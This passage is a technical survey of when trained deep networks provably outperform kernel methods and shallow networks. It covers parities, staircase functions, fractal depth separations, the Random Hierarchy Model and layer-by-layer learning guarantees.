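The bound holds for every kernel chosen without knowledge of the target, including the tangent kernel of a network of any depth. But it applies to squared error, and a predictor with a squared error close to 1 can still have the right sign on most inputs.

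### Parities and staircases

Parities are also hard for gradient descent, for a similar reason. With squared loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight depends on the target y only through the average of y·g, where g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. By Bessel's inequality again, the squares of these averages for N different parities add up to at most the average of g². For a typical parity, the average of y·g is therefore at most 1/√N times the root mean square of g.

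For three bits out of 100, the signal is 0.25 per cent, which a network can detect with enough examples. If the set of bits can have any size, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵, far below the sampling noise of any feasible training set. Kiani and colleagues make this argument precise for whole training runs with a statistical-query bound.

Staircase functions avoid the problem by adding one variable at a time. An example is

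y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

When a network starts training on the staircase function y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, x₁ is the only single variable that correlates with y, so the hidden units develop a weight on x₁. The derivative with respect to a unit's weight on x₂ then contains a multiple of x₁x₂, which also correlates with y. Once the units respond to both x₁ and x₂, the third term leads them to develop a weight on x₃ in the same way. The parity x₁x₂x₃ lacks the two lower-order terms. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* that gradient methods learn staircase functions efficiently. The difficulty depends on the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new variables that the function introduces at once, and is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the parity.

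A kernel method gains much less from the lower steps. Suppose the three variables are unknown, each term has a random sign, and the function is scaled to have an average square of 1. With 10,000 examples, the kernel method's space has at most 10,000 dimensions. At best, it covers all 100 single variables and all 4,950 pairs, which leaves 4,950 dimensions for 161,700 triples, so the method's average squared error is at least 0.32.

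This gives trained networks an advantage over kernels, but it doesn't give deep networks an advantage over shallow ones. One hidden layer is enough to learn a function that depends on only a few directions in the input (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*; Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025, *The Computational Advantage of Depth*).

### Networks that provably beat kernels

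In 2019, Colin Wei and co-authors proved that a two-layer network needs only on the order of d examples to learn the d-dimensional noisy XOR data that Ji and Telgarsky also studied, while the tangent kernel needs on the order of d². The result for the network assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li object that ordinary training may not find that solution. They tested this on degree-6 polynomials that depend on six of 40 input coordinates, using 5,000 training examples. They searched thoroughly over network sizes, learning rates and weight decay, but SGD never found weights as small as those they could construct by hand.

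Their own theorem is about what SGD actually reaches. The target has the form

F(x) + α·G(F(x)),

where F is a simple function, G is a more complicated one and α is small. The learner is a three-layer residual network, in which the first hidden layer feeds both the second hidden layer and the output. SGD trains both hidden layers together. The first learns an approximation of F, and the second then only has to learn G as a function of F, instead of learning the whole composition from the raw input.

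For the comparison with kernels, F is linear and G is a polynomial of degree k. On any input distribution, the network reaches a squared error of α^3.9 with on the order of d/α⁸ examples. On some simple distributions, every kernel method has an error above α² for at least 99 per cent of these targets, even with on the order of (d/α⁸)^(k/2) examples. With α = 0.1, the network's error is about 0.00013, while the kernel methods' error is above 0.01.

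This was arguably the first such result for ReLU networks without assumptions about the input distribution, but the complicated part contributes little to the target, and the network's error does not fall below about α⁴. The lower bound also requires a large d. A kernel can learn any polynomial of degree k from somewhat more than dᵏ examples, so for α = 0.1 the bound can hold only if d is above roughly 100 million. The theorem also leaves open whether a two-layer network could do as well as the three-layer one.

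### Efficient representation is not enough

It is much easier to prove that deep networks can represent some functions with fewer units than shallow ones. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it 20 times gives a sawtooth with 2²⁰ straight pieces. A network with 20 layers of two units each can compute this sawtooth. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so reproducing the sawtooth exactly takes over a million units. Matus Telgarsky proved that networks that are too shallow and too small have an average error of at least 1/32 on such functions. Zhao notes that this theorem is about approximation, not optimisation.

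*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) extended such results to every fixed depth. For any k ≥ 2, some function of d inputs needs a width of only order d⁴ at depth k + 1, but any network of depth k and width up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a squared error of at least 1/24 on it. To get below that error with 100 inputs, a network of depth 3 would need more than 3 × 10²⁷ units in a layer. The inputs in this construction lie exponentially far from the origin, and rescaling them to an ordinary size makes the function change exponentially fast instead. For larger k, a version without such extremes would settle long-standing open problems about Boolean circuits.

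Gradient descent may fail to learn a function even when a deep network can represent it with few units and a few examples are enough to determine it. Huang and colleagues study functions built from smaller functions of a few variables each. They prove that the number of examples needed depends on how many inputs each small function has, not on the total number of inputs. But their proof assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting network with a bounded weight norm, which gradient descent may not do. For example, it may fail to learn the parity of many bits, even though this function is a tree of two-bit parities.

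Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, used fractals to study the gap between deep and shallow networks. The simplest is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Positive examples lie in the pieces that remain, and negative ones in the gaps. A network of depth 2n + 1 and width 10 can separate them exactly, because each block of layers folds the two halves of the pattern onto each other, so the next block can treat them as one. A network with one hidden layer needs about 2ⁿ units.

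How well a shallow network can approximate the classes depends on which gaps contain the negative examples. If there are five rounds and the negative examples are spread evenly over them, a network that resolves only the largest gap classifies 60 per cent of examples correctly, and each further round it resolves adds ten percentage points. If all the negative examples lie in the smallest gaps, resolving the first four rounds gives no improvement over 50 per cent.

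In this second case gradient descent fails as well. Consider 50 rounds and a network of depth 101 and width 100, which is large enough to represent the classes exactly. With probability at least 99 per cent, the gradient of the expected loss at the random starting weights is zero:

- After 49 rounds, the remaining pieces have a total length of about two billionths of the original interval. The network's bends almost certainly all miss them, so its output is a straight line on each piece.
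- Within each piece, the positive examples lie in the outer thirds and the negative ones in the middle third. Both have the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

The noise in SGD would still move the weights, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that this is very unlikely to help because the loss is so flat almost everywhere.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that on any distribution where shallow networks can do almost no better than guessing, gradient-based training of a deep network will also fail, even if the deep network could represent the classes perfectly. If they are right, depth could help only where a shallow network already partly succeeds. Their proof that gradients vanish covers only Cantor sets.

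Their experiments mostly agree with the conjecture. They trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly, deeper networks were more accurate for a given number of weights, and a wide network of depth 5 made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply as more negative examples were moved into the smallest gaps. For the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, this shift had no effect on sufficiently wide networks, perhaps because five rounds produce relatively few pieces there.

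### Targets with several hidden stages

Dandi and colleagues constructed targets that a network can learn one stage at a time. In their main example, the input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers:

1. √d fixed directions in the input space give √d hidden features.
2. A cubic polynomial of each feature, added up with fixed weights, gives a single number h.
3. The label is tanh(h).

With d = 10,000 there are 100 hidden features. Their directions consist of a million numbers, so learning them should take about a million examples. A cubic polynomial in 100 features also has on the order of a million coefficients. Once the network has computed h, learning the tanh is a one-dimensional problem that needs very few examples. The table gives the predicted orders of magnitude for three kinds of learner.

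| Learner | Examples before it beats guessing | What it learns at that point | Examples for the next improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d² = 100 million | Quadratic part | d³ = 10¹² |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 = 1 million | Cubic approximation | d³ = 10¹² |
| Three-layer network | d^1.5 = 1 million | Whole function | none needed |

A two-layer network can find the 100 features, and its output layer then works like a kernel method on them. The network learns a cubic approximation to the label, but the next terms have degree 6 in the features, and 100⁶ is 10¹². The three-layer network can use its extra layer to compute h.

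An earlier theorem by other researchers supports the first row, but the second row rests on counting parameters. Dandi and colleagues proved a version of the third row for a special training procedure, which trains the first layer, resets the second layer and updates it with one large gradient step, and then fits the output layer, using new examples each time. Their theorem also excludes outer functions with certain higher-degree components, such as the tanh in the example.

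In simulations with fewer restrictions, the three-layer network started to learn at about d^1.5 examples and reached a lower error than the lowest predicted for a two-layer network. Dandi and colleagues also trained all the layers together with ordinary backpropagation, and report that the same mechanism seems to operate there.

The theorem requires each stage to correlate with the label in a simple way. The outer function must have a linear component, so that h itself correlates with the label, and the polynomial must have a quadratic component. The condition fails if the label is the sign of a product of three such numbers, h₁h₂h₃, which is a parity.

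Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, analyse a target that composes two quadratic stages, with d^ε features in between, where d is the input dimension. Kernel methods need on the order of d⁴ examples because the composition has degree 4, while a three-layer method should need only about d^(2+ε). With d = 100 and ε = ½, that is roughly 100 million examples for kernel methods and 100,000 for the three-layer method. The three-layer estimate depends on an unproved conjecture about recovering the first stage, and the method uses explicit matrix computations instead of gradient descent.

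### The Random Hierarchy Model

The targets above have two or three stages. Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of tasks with any number of levels. It generates data with a grammar in which a class label expands into s high-level symbols, each of these expands into s symbols of the next level, and after L levels the result is an input of s^L letters. Every symbol has m alternative expansions, called synonyms, and the model samples one at random each time. No two symbols share an expansion, so the input always determines the label. The expansion rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed.

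A small grammar with s = 2, L = 2 and m = 2 shows how learning can proceed. Its classes are + and −, its hidden symbols are P, Q and R, and its letters are a, b and c.

- The class + expands into PQ or RP, and the class − into QR or PP.
- P expands into ab or ca, Q into bb or ac, and R into cb or ba.

Each class has eight strings. The string abbb, for instance, belongs to +, because ab comes from P, bb comes from Q, and PQ comes from +. The learner sees only strings and labels, never the hidden symbols. But it can count how often each opening pair occurs in each class:

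| Opening pair | Hidden symbol | Share of strings in class + |
|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | P | 50% |
| bb or ac | Q | 0% |
| cb or ba | R | 100% |

Synonyms have identical shares, and in this grammar different symbols have different shares. A learner can therefore group the six pairs into three symbols without knowing the grammar. After that, only four two-symbol strings remain, and their labels are easy to learn. The learner can then classify a string it has never seen, such as caac.

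The same counting gives an estimate of the number of examples needed. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, each class has 8³ = 512 sequences of choices that lead to the opening pair, so about eight sequences produce each of the 64 possible pairs. Because the rules are random, this number varies by about √8, or 35 per cent, and this variation is the signal. In a training set of P examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about P/512 times. The sampling noise falls to the size of the signal when P/512 is about 8, or P = 4,096. In general, the estimate is n_c·m^L for n_c classes.

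Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many such tasks. The number of training examples needed to reduce the error to a tenth of the guessing rate closely followed n_c·m^L. At about the same number, swapping synonyms stopped affecting the hidden layers. In the example, 4,096 is 0.024 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of all possible inputs. Deep networks whose weights barely moved during training, as in the tangent-kernel regime, also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the grammar. The advantage in these experiments therefore required both depth and learned features, but the evidence on depth is limited because the two-layer experiments covered only grammars with L = s = 2.

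In a further experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues removed the signal by choosing rules under which every group of symbols is equally common in all classes, at every level. The deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. With two symbols, two classes and two expansions per symbol, this version of the model is the parity problem. The result is consistent with the conjecture of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, since the hierarchy did not help without partial clues in the low-level features.

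### A proof for any number of levels

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars from about m^L examples. The network has one layer per level and is given s, so it divides its input into the correct groups. Training starts with the layer closest to the input. That layer learns to predict the label from the first group of letters alone, using a least-squares fit on fixed random features of the group. Its output approximates the class probabilities given the group, like the shares in the table for the small grammar. Synonyms therefore get nearly the same output. The next layer is then trained on these outputs in the same way, one level higher.

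Although each layer on its own is close to a kernel method, the network as a whole is not, because every layer after the first uses features that the layers below learned from the labels.

Ren and colleagues name three conditions that together allow this kind of layer-by-layer learning:

- *The label correlates with the lower-level parts.* In the small grammar, a string that starts with bb is always in class −.
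- *The signal is clean.* A layer that fits the label must not pick up errors that later layers cannot undo. Here, once the first symbol is P, the choice between ab and ca is independent of the label and of the rest of the string, so the choice cannot mislead the layer.
- *The lower-level features are identifiable.* Fitting the label has to produce features that the next layer can use. If P and Q had the same share of + strings, the first layer would merge them.

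They describe the conditions as sufficient but not necessary. They also show that random rules satisfy the assumptions of their theorem with high probability when m, s and the number of symbols grow like log d, where d is the input length.

A shallow network is conjectured to need on the order of m^(s^L) examples. With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the leading term is 512 for the deep network and 16,777,216 for the shallow one. The theorem multiplies the 512 by other factors. With eight symbols per level, the factors that depend only on the size of the grammar raise it to 12.6 million, before constants and logarithms. At this size, the guarantee is hardly better than seeing every input. With one more level, the same calculation gives 1.3 × 10⁸ for the deep network and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for the shallow one.

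The requirement for shallow networks is unproven and rests on a heuristic argument and the two-layer experiments. According to Ren and colleagues, the only proofs that *training* benefits from greater depth compare three-layer networks with two-layer ones.

### A signal that each layer can detect

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a more general criterion. Depth helps when each layer exposes a new signal that is simple in terms of the features learned so far and strong enough to detect in the available data. They derive it from a simplified version of training, which applies to networks with very small starting weights whose layers learn one after another. At each layer, the method does the following:

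1. It measures how strongly each current feature, and each product of two features, correlates with the label.
2. It keeps the few directions in feature space with the strongest correlations.
3. It passes these through random nonlinear units to create the features for the next layer.

A direction with correlation ρ stands out from the noise when ρ is well above √(D/n), where D is roughly the number of remaining independent features, so the number of examples needed is of order D/ρ². The proof by Ren and colleagues has the same form. In their grammars, the class probabilities for different symbols at level l differ by about m^(−l/2), and the number of examples needed grows like m^l, so the lowest level needs the most. This may explain why Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks learned the synonyms of all levels at the same training-set size, since a set large enough for the lowest level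 is more than enough for the others.

The criterion is a measurable version of Ren and colleagues' first condition, that the label correlates with the lower-level parts. It covers only part of the other two conditions, because a strong correlation does not ensure that the selected features keep different symbols apart or that small errors in one layer stay small in the next. But one can apply the criterion to data whose hierarchy is unknown, because it uses only the current features and the labels.

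For the parity of three bits, all the correlations in the first step are zero, so the method correctly predicts failure. But the method also fails on the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Its first layer finds x₁ and x₂ but discards x₃, which has no correlation with the label on its own or in a product with one other variable. Gradient descent can learn x₃ because it keeps adjusting the first layer after finding x₁ and x₂. The 2026 paper by Dandi and colleagues acknowledges that repeated passes can overcome such limits, and leaves a multi-pass version of the method to future work.

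### Real data and ordinary training

The Random Hierarchy Model need not satisfy the conditions behind the earlier guarantees. Its inputs can fill the space of all possible strings, so they need not lie on a low-dimensional surface. The label depends on every letter, and changing a single letter can change it. The model may therefore have structure that deep networks can use but fixed features cannot.

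The data model is also much tidier than real data. Every symbol has the same number of equally likely expansions, no expansion is ambiguous, and each part always appears in the same place. In real photographs, the position of an object varies, and in language the meaning of a word depends on its context. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding errors and unequal frequencies to the model. The proof by Ren and colleagues also relies on knowing how the letters group together, and they leave open the case where the grouping is unknown.

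Cagnetta and colleagues compared their formula with CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, it gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. The match is weak evidence because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and assuming four levels would change the range to about 6,000 to 500,000.

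A more direct test of the detectable-signal criterion used CIFAR-10 images divided into animals and vehicles. The simplified method matched or beat networks that were early in layer-by-layer gradient descent, especially with little data. Individual features also emerged near the predicted training-set sizes. These results support the account of how networks find their first features, but not an account of their final accuracy.

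Ordinary training adjusts all the layers at once and reuses examples many times. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks this way with SGD and found the same m^L law that Ren and colleagues later proved for layer-by-layer training. This suggests that the proof captures the main mechanism, at least for these grammars.

Layer-by-layer training can reduce accuracy, though. In the setting of Allen-Zhu and Li, a first layer trained alone and then frozen would have an error of order α, because it cannot represent the complicated part of the target. The second layer might be unable to correct the resulting inaccurate features. Their proof requires both layers to learn together. In a follow-up paper, they show that the upper layer can also help correct the lower one during joint training, which brings the error arbitrarily close to zero. The clean-signal condition of Ren and colleagues excludes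 targets that need this correction.
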